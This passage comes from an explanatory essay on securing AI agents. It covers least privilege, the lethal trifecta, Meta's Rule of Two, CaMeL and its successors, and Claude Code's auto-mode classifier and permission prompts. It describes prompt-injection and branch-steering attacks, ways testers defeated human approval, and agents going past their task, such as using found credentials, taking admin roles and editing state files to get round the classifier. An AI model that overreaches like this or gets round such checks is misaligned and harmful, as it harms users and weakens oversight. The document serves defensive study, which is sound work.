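But the company can calculate its worst-case loss without treating it as certain, then weigh each precaution's benefit against its drawbacks. Making deletions recoverable saves $199,000 a year on average, so it is worthwhile on Schneier's own terms if it costs less than that. Cutting the agent off from the database would save only $1,000 more a year and might make the agent useless for the job. Schneier is right that the calculation should include the drawbacks of precautions, which for agents often consist of work they can no longer do.

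Another reply is that the probabilities may not be available. *Possibilistic thinking*, a scholarly defence of the approach that Schneier criticises, argues that large disasters do not provide a meaningful distribution for estimating the next one. It recommends considering consequences as well as their probability.

An attacker makes estimates harder still, because a year without incidents may only mean that nobody has tried yet. Many of the examples in Schneier's 2010 essay concern terrorism, however, which also involves an opponent, so this point is weaker as a reply to Schneier. An opponent makes past frequencies less reliable but does not make every precaution worthwhile. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, holds that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in the general case but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in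 specific cases. One reader disputed the claim of impossibility, arguing that a different model architecture might not have the weakness.

In his 2015 talk *Security in an Age of Catastrophic Risk*, Schneier prefers agility and resilience as the answer to very unlikely and very damaging attacks. In the terms used here, resilience lowers *L*, one of the two ways to lower the worst-case loss. Someone who rejects worst-case thinking may therefore buy the same backups as someone who practises it.

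Worst-case reasoning can support opposite conclusions, because refusing to give an agent some power can also have a terrible outcome. If an agent is not allowed to restart a failed server at night, a hospital could be without its records until morning. Designers can address this by treating inaction as an option and working out its worst case too, much as hazard analysts ask what happens if nobody gives a command.

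### Deciding what counts as possible

All of this assumes the designer knows what is in *A*. For an agent that can only book or cancel gym classes, a designer can go through the commands and work out the worst use of each. A general agent with a command line and an internet connection can run any program it can write and send any text to anyone. Even with only 10 tools and 20 steps, it could make 10²⁰ different sequences of calls, not counting the different inputs to each call.

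The possible losses also have no obvious limit. A deleted file might disrupt a hospital's staffing, and an email might persuade its reader to do something the agent could not do itself. For a general agent, max *L*(*a*) therefore has no upper bound until someone decides which actions and consequences count as possible. Until then, every general agent looks equally unacceptable, and worst-case reasoning cannot help designers choose between designs.

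Cryptographers get useful results because they write down what the opponent can do. They assume an eavesdropper can read every message but does not already have the secret key, since no method could work against someone who did. People who study advanced AI agree less about which capabilities to assume. Shlegeris gives less weight than Yudkowsky does to the possibility that an AI could become so capable during training that it exploits unknown physics to escape from a computer with no network connection.

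Similar judgements affect ordinary test results. Anthropic fairly describes the test with Gray Swan's stronger attacker as reflecting a "highly permissive threat model", because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios it faced in the test, but it published the results anyway. Sonnet 5 failed in about a fifth of attempts against this attacker and in 3 per 1,000 against the weaker one, so the failure rate a reader should expect depends on which attacker they consider realistic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its reliance on such judgements explicit. Its argument about models that pursue unintended goals includes a separate claim that its threat modelling is sufficient.

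An enforced limit can replace some of this judgement. If an agent pays with a prepaid card that holds $500, it can spend no more than $500 with that card, whatever the model outputs. The card doesn't limit other kinds of loss, such as those from a bad contract the agent agrees to by email. The limit also holds only if the bank refuses payments above the balance and nobody adds money because the agent asked for it. If the designer records these assumptions beside the $500 figure, colleagues can check and dispute them.

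### Choosing between expected and worst-case loss

If an organisation could recover from an agent's action, even after the agent had repeated it many times before anyone noticed, it should use expected loss to assess the risk. It can then compare safeguards by weighing the losses each would prevent against its drawbacks, including the useful work it would block. If an attacker could cause the action, the organisation has to account for deliberate attacks when it estimates how often the action will happen.

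The organisation should assume the worst about an action it could not recover from if an attacker could cause the action or there is no reliable record of how often it happens. It should then change *A* or *L* until it could survive the action. If that would cost more than the agent is worth, it should not give the agent the job. Expected loss is a reasonable guide to an unrecoverable loss only when the rate is well established, nobody can raise it on purpose, and someone such as an insurer can spread the cost over many cases.

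For the email assistant, expected loss is a suitable way to assess the risk of putting a message in the wrong folder. Sending confidential messages to a stranger calls for a worst-case assumption, because nobody can recall them and strangers can write to the assistant whenever they like. This assumption is warranted even when the measured failure rate is low. Willison (2026) reported in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that, by June 2026, about 2,000 people had failed in 6,000 attempts to hack Irarrázaval's agent. The true success rate for attacks of the same kind could still be as high as 1 in 2,000, and a more skilled attacker might do better. Willison agreed that developers had made such attacks much harder, but still advised against any production system in which a successful attack could cause irreversible damage.

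## Limits that hold whatever the model does

Designers who assume the worst about an agent need enforced limits, such as a prepaid card, that hold even if it misbehaves. Each limit prevents a particular kind of harm but not others.

### Least privilege

The basic principle for setting such limits is least privilege, which means that every program and user should have only the access the job requires. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists it as one of eight design principles for secure systems.

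Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, apply limits of this kind to an assistant that books appointments and restaurant tables. A user might ask for a table for three at 9pm and also ask whether a friend has any bookings that week. If the assistant can read everyone's calendar, only the model's judgement protects the friend's privacy. If the harness restricts it to the user's own access, the assistant can't look up bookings the user isn't allowed to see. The harness can also show the assistant when the user is free but hide event descriptions, because a stranger could send an invitation with instructions in its description.

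Neither measure stops a hotel from writing "always book this hotel" in its own listing. The assistant has to read listings to do its job, and least privilege removes only the access that a job does not need.

The table applies the same reasoning to the most common enforced limits.

| Limit | Harm it removes | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credential | The agent uses a key for something other than its purpose | The agent misuses the key within its purpose |
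| Short-lived credential | Someone uses a key after it has expired | Anything the agent does while the key still works |
| Sandbox | The agent damages files and programs outside it | Damage inside it, or through tools that run elsewhere |
| Network allowlist | The agent exchanges data with sites that are not on the list | Leaks through a listed site where strangers can read what the agent posts |
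| Spending cap | Losses above the cap from that account | Bad purchases below the cap |
| Recoverable deletion | The agent destroys data for good | Interrupted service, stolen data and false entries |

A narrow credential would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, because a token that could only add and remove web addresses could not have deleted a storage volume. An agent could still have used such a token to take the company's website offline. An expiry date would have helped only if the token had already expired when the agent found it in a stray file. Even a token that lasts ten minutes gives an agent plenty of time to do damage while it still works.

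The details of a limit matter as much as its type. A cap of $500 on each payment, with no cap on the total, lets an agent lose $100,000 in 200 payments. Railway's 48-hour delay protects a customer only if they notice the deletion in time, and a volume deleted on a Friday evening is gone by Sunday evening, before most offices reopen. The delay also gives no protection if the agent's credentials let it shorten the delay or empty the store of deleted items.

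### The lethal trifecta

A backup can restore deleted data, but nothing can undo a leak. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines confinement as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. An agent that reads strangers' text is like a borrowed program, because a stranger may be controlling it.

Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the danger comes from giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can trick such an agent into collecting the data and sending it out. GitHub's official MCP server, which connects agents to the code-hosting site, combined all three abilities in a single tool. It could read bug reports that anyone could file, see private code, and publish proposed changes where the attacker could read them.

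Taking away any one of the three abilities prevents this kind of theft. Without private data there is nothing to steal, without untrusted content the attacker has no way to give instructions, and without outside communication the data stays where it is. Willison considers outside communication generally the easiest to remove. But designers have to find every way data can leave, including links the user clicks and the display of an ordinary answer, which EchoLeak exploited.

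Product makers have usually fixed such attacks by blocking the route the attacker used to send data out. People who combine tools from different suppliers have no one to do this for them, so Willison advises them to avoid the combination altogether.

OpenAI now offers a version of this limit as a setting in ChatGPT. According to the help page *Lockdown Mode*, the setting restricts web browsing to stored copies of pages and switches off agent mode and deep research. It also stops ChatGPT from downloading files and from showing images from the web. A planted instruction can still reach the model through a stored page or an uploaded file and spoil an answer. OpenAI does not guarantee that data cannot leak, because a connected app or an unforeseen combination of features may still let data out. The setting does not affect network access in Codex. Users can also turn it off for a single chat,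 which an attacker might persuade them to do.

Willison (2026) approves of the design because it does not rely on an AI system to recognise an attack. But he also points out that the setting's existence implies that ChatGPT's normal settings do not robustly protect against a determined data thief.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Theft is only one of the things an attacker might want. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, extends the trifecta to cover damage too. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

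- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or another reliable check must validate them. Meta borrowed the form of the rule from the Chromium browser project. Chromium's 2019 version, quoted by Willison (2025), lets programmers combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

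Meta applies the rule to a travel assistant that searches the web and holds the customer's private details. Because the assistant already has the first two properties, Meta restricts what it can do to the outside world. The customer must confirm every reservation and payment. The assistant may open only web addresses that come from trusted sources, never ones it has composed itself, because it could include the customer's details in them. The restriction on addresses is an enforced limit, but the confirmation is only partly one, because the harness can guarantee that the question appears but not that the customer reads it.

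Meta's coding agent writes and runs code across a company's internal systems, including some that serve customers. Because it must reach and change sensitive systems, Meta filters out untrustworthy inputs based on who wrote them. Many coding agents could not work that way because they need to consult public documentation or strangers' bug reports. A developer could instead let such an agent browse freely in a sandbox that contains no private code or passwords.

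An agent may also change configuration during a session. For example, it could research a problem on the open web, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it gains access to internal systems. Meta specifies that this switch must be one-way, because if the agent could go back online, its prompt would still contain any instructions it had picked up on the web, along with the company's private data.

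Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule as the best practical advice available but objected that Meta's diagram labelled every combination of two properties "safe". He argued that an agent that reads untrustworthy input and can change things may do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" meant any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without access to those can only change things of little importance, for instance inside a sandbox. Meta nevertheless changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

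Ayzenberg's reply saves the rule by making it depend heavily on what the designer considers sensitive. Few people would consider a gym's class bookings sensitive, but another customer lost a place when an agent changed them.

Meta allows its coding agent both sensitive access and the power to change things. An agent with this pair can cause a disaster even without an attacker, as PocketOS discovered. Meta warns that the rule is not enough to protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, or against lesser effects of prompt injection such as misinformation in an answer. A design that follows the rule can also fail if a user blindly confirms a warning. Meta therefore presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, not a substitute.

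### Deciding what to do before reading

When an agent needs all three properties and has to work without someone approving every step, designers can control how untrusted text affects its actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six design patterns that follow this principle to different degrees.

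| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Get it to choose the wrong action, if the attacker can influence the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the contents of a call, such as the text of an email |
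| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Get the attacker's own document misjudged |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads outside text but has no tools | Falsify what the second model extracts |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | Falsify the data that the program handles |
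| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request from the prompt once it has served its purpose | Influence the steps that come before the deletion |

Context minimisation is meant to protect against malicious users. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to give a large discount. The system turns the request into a database search, deletes the customer's wording and only then lets the model write a reply.

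All six patterns reduce an agent's flexibility. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on today's kind of language model can offer reliable guarantees, so they ask which narrower agents can.

### CaMeL, step by step

Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023. Two years later, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out a gap in it. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. Although an attacker who can edit the notes cannot change the agent's plan, they can replace Bob's address with their own, and the agent will then follow its plan and send them the document.

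Their system, CaMeL, closes this gap by tracking where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025) explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* using the example of a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The planning model receives the request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the language Python. The program fetches the last email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder to that address.
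2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it with tags that record its source and who may read it.
3. The program asks a second model to find the address. This model reads the email but has no tools, and its answer must have the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter stores the answer and gives it the email's tags, because the address came from the email.
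5. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies a policy, a small piece of code that examines the tool call and the tags on its inputs. The policy might allow known addresses and ask the user about any other.

If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, that instruction never reaches the planning model, and the second model cannot carry it out. At worst, the second model returns the attacker's address, and the policy intervenes. CaMeL's tags distinguish the user's authority from everything the agent has read, which Hardy's compiler could not do.

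### What the tests found

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) report the most recent comparison of agents with and without CaMeL. They adapted AgentDojo, a widely used test with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, messaging and travel, and 35 attacker goals. In their version, a coordinating agent delegates work to specialists, such as one for email and one for the calendar. They ran 949 attacks on each model in each configuration. They used no policies, so the results reflect only the separation between planning and reading.

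| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

Most of the improvement in the average comes from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so this test cannot show whether CaMeL makes it safer. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, since attackers who adapted their methods in a large competition had some success against every leading model they tried. CaMeL's structure is a better reason to trust it than these results, because the protection it provides does not depend on which attacks a benchmark includes.

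The few attacks that got past CaMeL all exploited the connections between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrate this with a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL. A user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, but an attacker has planted an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside email address as well. The first two agents treat the database's contents as untrusted and follow their plans. But the coordinating agent puts the summary into its written request to the notification agent, which trusts that request as if it came from its user. The notification agent therefore plans an extra email to the attacker.

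Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter refuses any instruction that contains material from a tool. None of the 949 attempts on each model succeeded against it, which is still compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.4%.

Other successors extend the policies. CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, which makes it hard to express a rule about a whole task. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give the example of a security team that requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL might work through a long investigation before discovering that its plan never asks for approval. CaMeLoT turns the plan into a map of all the paths the program could take and checks rules such as this one before anything runs:

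Always (the plan disconnects a computer ⇒ the team has approved the disconnection)

If some path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT describes that path to the planning model, which can then revise the plan. The check is conservative, especially with programs that repeat steps, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL's central guarantee, control-flow integrity, is that untrusted data can affect which planned steps the agent takes but cannot add new ones. With suitable policies, CaMeL also guarantees that data goes only to permitted recipients. Both guarantees hold however persuasive the planted text is, as long as the interpreter works correctly.

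CaMeL's guarantee does not protect against a wrong request or a wrong plan. CaMeL treats whatever the user types as trusted, including text unwittingly copied from an attacker's website. It also trusts the planning model. If that model misinterprets a request to tidy up a test system and writes a program that deletes the live database, every step comes from the plan and uses no untrusted data. CaMeL would therefore not necessarily have stopped the PocketOS deletion, whereas a narrower token would have. A designer who assumes that the model itself may take the worst action available to it needs least privilege even when using CaMeL.

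Permitted actions can also cause harm. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The plan fixes the recipient, but an instruction planted in a calendar entry can rewrite the message. If an email assistant drafts a reply to an attacker, the model that reads the email could hide sensitive information in invisible characters. Restricting mail to colleagues would keep the data inside the company, but the assistant could still send a colleague a message saying to ignore a security alert.

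Agents that operate a computer through its screen are especially exposed to attack, because a click can do almost anything. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) have the planning model plan in advance for possible situations, such as a cookie notice. An attacker can place a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, so that the agent follows its plan for closing the notice and lands on the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, because the attacker chooses among branches the plan already contains. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes fixing the permitted websites and tools for each branch beforehand, and asking the user for any security-critical detail that no authorised source can supply.

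Finally, the harness itself can have flaws. Garby (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, notes that CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its tracking is complete, and gives examples where it is not. A program might set an answer to "no" and change it to "yes" if a confidential email mentions a merger. If the email doesn't mention one, the answer keeps its original tags, which don't link it to the email, even though someone who sees the "no" can infer that the email doesn't mention a merger. One such leak reveals very little, but Peters-Gill and colleagues report a related weakness in which CaMeL retries a failed program and may reveal a little more each time.

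Policies are another source of error because people have to write and maintain them, which Debenedetti and colleagues list among CaMeL's drawbacks. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is very uneasy about any design that expects ordinary users to think about these policies.

### The loss of usefulness

CaMeL also makes agents less capable. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the effect on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a test in which agents answer questions about industrial equipment. Putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. The two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models. The loss therefore seems to shrink as models get better at planning.

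Another comparison, on the original AgentDojo, is less favourable to CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw, a competing defence, completed 59. SecureClaw's own developers ran the test and had to adapt CaMeL's software for it, so the result may understate CaMeL's performance. Performance also depends heavily on the set-up. Peters-Gill and colleagues, for instance, had to add a description of every tool's output format, because the planning model must write code to handle results it never receives.

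A defence against attackers, such as CaMeL, can make some accidents more likely. Most of the task failures in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests occurred because CaMeL can follow only the paths it planned, whereas an ordinary agent can change its approach when it finds something unexpected. In several cases, a specialist agent could not find data for the requested dates or equipment and returned data for something similar, and the coordinating agent's program continued without detecting the substitution.

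The planning model has to anticipate much more when an agent works through a screen. Foerster and colleagues' plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks.

Whether the loss is acceptable depends on the agent's task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email and calendar assistant would lose little, because strangers' messages should rarely determine which actions it takes. The same is largely true of a booking agent, which can plan to search, compare and reserve before it reads any listings. A coding agent looking for a bug would lose more, because each error message may change what it should do next. It is usually better to let such an agent react freely inside a sandbox, with narrow credentials and no access to live data.

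## Checks that work most of the time

Even a coding agent with narrow credentials and a sandbox can delete the wrong branch (a separate line of work on the same code). No fixed rule can identify the wrong branch, because that depends on what the user wanted. For such cases designers rely on statistical checks, which stop some measured share of bad actions and let the rest through. The check may be a person who approves each action or a classifier, a model that labels each action as allowed or blocked.

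At first, Claude Code asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. People who tired of this could set up a sandbox, which took effort to configure, or switch off all the prompts. In March 2026 Anthropic described a middle option called auto mode, in which a classifier handles most of the approvals. According to Anthropic's current documentation, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan, so for many developers a model now makes most of the approval decisions they used to make themselves.

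### Four causes and one check

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a threat model with four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

| Cause | What happens |
|---|---|
| Overeagerness | The agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve, for instance by using a credential it happened to find |
| Honest mistake | The agent misjudges the blast radius, for instance by treating a shared resource as a test copy |
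| Prompt injection | Instructions planted in a file or web page redirect the agent |
| Misaligned model | The agent pursues a goal of its own |

The PocketOS deletion combined overeagerness with an honest mistake, since the agent used a token from an unrelated file and guessed wrongly about what it was deleting. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a benchmark of 500 scenarios, illustrates overeagerness with a smaller case in which a user asks an agent to clean up a folder containing two junk files and an old backup of credentials. An agent that deletes all three completes the cleanup but also destroys a backup the user never authorized it to delete.

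One check can cover all four causes because each leads to harm through a tool call. Suppose an agent tries to send a file of passwords to an outside website. It may have been trying to get help with a fault, mistaken the site for the company's own, obeyed a planted instruction or pursued some aim of its own. In each case the user didn't ask for the file to be sent, so the check can block the action without knowing why the agent tried it. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing records and Claude chose a role with full administrative control, so the classifier checking its actions only had to compare that choice with the request.

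Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls before the classifier evaluates an action. The classifier still receives the user's messages and the tool calls, so the agent cannot argue for a bad action, and text planted in a web page does not reach the classifier directly. But this also removes useful evidence. For example, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier's input does not show whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it.

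The classifier works better against some causes of unwanted actions than others. Anthropic tuned it to catch overeagerness and honest mistakes, for which it had real examples, and said in March that it did not see misaligned models causing such actions in practice. An attacker or a misaligned model could choose an action that looks like part of the task, so a miss rate measured on mistakes does not apply to them. Outside researchers have got attacks past the classifier, and Anthropic has used their results to strengthen it.

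Auto mode has a separate defence against prompt injection, which scans incoming material and warns the agent about suspicious text. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test by Trajectory Labs in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode added.

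### Three tiers and two stages

Most actions skip the classifier. The harness sorts them into three tiers:

1. It allows tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches, and actions that the user's own rules permit. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run whatever program it likes.
2. It allows edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review and reverse them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of the code.
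3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including most commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. The first quickly answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If the first stage flags an action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons through it before deciding. The classifier's default instructions cover more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage, switching off logs and interfering with jobs the agent did not start.

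When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions again. Claude Code also refuses an action if the classifier fails to return a verdict, so a broken classifier stops work instead of letting actions through unchecked.

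### The results of March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its employees' sessions and 52 real overreaching actions, which employees had refused at the time or someone had flagged afterwards. It also generated 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside for the test.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
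|---|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second pass reduces the number of needless blocks from 850 to 40 in 10,000, but it also lets through more than twice as many overreaching actions. A designer can adjust a classifier to make fewer errors of one kind, but usually cannot reduce both kinds without a better classifier. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions.

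The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions. The classifier missed about nine of them, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. Those cases may be harder for a classifier to catch too, which would make the true miss rate higher.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but accepted something that resembled the user's consent without checking whether it covered the action's full effect. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes) has not asked the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions to correct this, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

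Anthropic concludes that auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all the prompts, but arguably a step backwards for people who read each one carefully. Its overall effect therefore depends heavily on how many people are in each group.

### Approval fatigue

People who approve a long series of harmless requests tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March article and 97% according to its August one. A careful reader would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of them were safe, so these figures do not prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, compared with 3% of individual actions, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission prompts switched off.

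To measure attention to permission prompts directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, knowing that they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

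The testers' attention declined as they worked. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change. Combining the two would have raised the total caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%, because the testers caught just 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

The testers were not working on their own code, and approving the command never ran anything dangerous. Developers guarding their own company's database have more reason to read carefully, so the study may understate how much they would catch. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more attentive than usual. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it published the study when it announced that auto mode would become the default.

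Anthropic's figures from real use show the same pattern but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own modes, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. For instance, people who approve actions by hand may do riskier work.

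An independent experiment found people much more attentive. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who reviewed every action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. In another group, a model approved the actions it considered safe and referred the rest to the participant. It referred all seven overreaching actions, but participants approved 46% of them.

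The gap between 13.6% and 59.6% probably has several causes. Yan's participants made at most 18 decisions and read descriptions in plain language, and more than a third of the actions they saw were overreaches. Anthropic's testers had to notice a single bad command, possibly after dozens of harmless ones. Yan's participants also risked nothing of their own, and some of the overreaches were mild. In the group asked to approve each action individually, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have liked the idea.

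Knowing about the danger does not seem to make people check more closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action, such as running privileged commands or reading sensitive files, without close review. The share was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who did not. Heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions, but the association remained after an adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relied on self-reports and a non-representative sample.

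### Why one test found an 81% miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) reported a much worse result for auto mode. The team, which was independent, gave Claude Code 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files or branches. Each request had a clear purpose but was deliberately vague about details such as which items to change. An answer key recorded what the agent was entitled to change, and auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond that (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

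One reason for the difference from Anthropic's 17% is that many actions never reached the classifier. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were edits to files inside the project folder, which the second tier allows automatically. When the agent could not find the command it expected for deleting old files, it often edited the files that recorded the system's state instead, with the same effect. The tiers are designed for dangerous actions that go through commands, and these edits did not. The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it evaluated, missing 70.3% of the overreaches and blocking 31.9% of the legitimate actions.

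The two tests also used very different cases. Anthropic's 52 actions were overreaches that someone had recognised, whereas Ji and colleagues chose requests in which the limits were hard to recognise. They say their result reflects a different workload and does not contradict Anthropic's.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study from November, explains why those cases were so hard. The study ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of three coding agents.

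| Agent | Out-of-scope actions missed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Claude Code's classifier blocked 46% of the out-of-scope actions and 37% of the authorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Its miss rate of 54% is lower than April's 70.3%, but with only 24 out-of-scope actions the true rate could be between about 35% and 72%, so the classifier may not have improved.

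Yang and colleagues then found that 132 of the three agents' 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, for example, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allows it to delete only the user's own files, but the request does not mention ownership.

When the researchers added a sentence to each request specifying the permitted environment, owner and part of the software, Claude Code's classifier missed 2 of the same 24 actions instead of 16, and its rate of needless blocks fell from 42% to 2%. The agents' behavior also improved, with no out-of-scope actions attempted in 384 new runs with the added sentence.

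The starting figure of 16 misses differs from the 13 in the table because the researchers had run the classifier on the same actions again. A third run produced 10 misses.

The 81% figure therefore mostly describes what happens when nobody has told the agent or the classifier where the limits are. The 17% figure describes overreach that a colleague would notice. A user's own miss rate may be closer to one or the other, depending on how precisely they write their requests. Vague requests only partly explain the misses, however, because Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. By that standard, it should have blocked many of the agent's guesses.

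A more capable classifier does not necessarily make these checks more reliable. When Yang and colleagues substituted Claude Opus 5.5 as Claude Code's classifier, the misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the model refused to answer in the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, the number blocked rose from 23 to 134. For Codex and Qwen Code, a stronger model did not reduce the misses at all.

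More information helped once the limits were clear. Yang and colleagues tested nine models with the same procedure. Even with the added sentence, the models missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations when they could not read the results of earlier tool calls, but only 4% when they could. Hiding tool results protects Claude Code's classifier from planted text, but it can also prevent the classifier from seeing whose job the agent is about to cancel.

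Users can state limits in the conversation, for instance by telling Claude not to publish anything before they have reviewed it. The classifier then blocks actions that would break those limits. But it rereads the conversation each time to find the instruction, which can be lost when the software condenses a long session. For users who need a guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which the harness enforces.

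### Making approval harder to defeat

Human approval also fails against deliberate attacks. Microsoft's testers defeated it more consistently than any other safeguard. They wore people down with repeated requests, split a harmful plan into steps that each seemed too minor to need review, and exploited systems in which the model decides when to ask for approval. In several tests, an attack that began with an incoming message led to a serious result, such as stolen data, without anyone doing anything after starting the agent.

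Microsoft recommends several changes that can apply to the email assistant. If the assistant asks permission to "tidy the mailbox and update the team", the harness should split the request into separate actions, so that the employee can let it archive old newsletters but refuse a message to an outside address. The harness should base the description on the tool calls, not on the agent's own account, because a hijacked agent could describe forwarding confidential mail as an update. Fixed code should determine when approval is needed.

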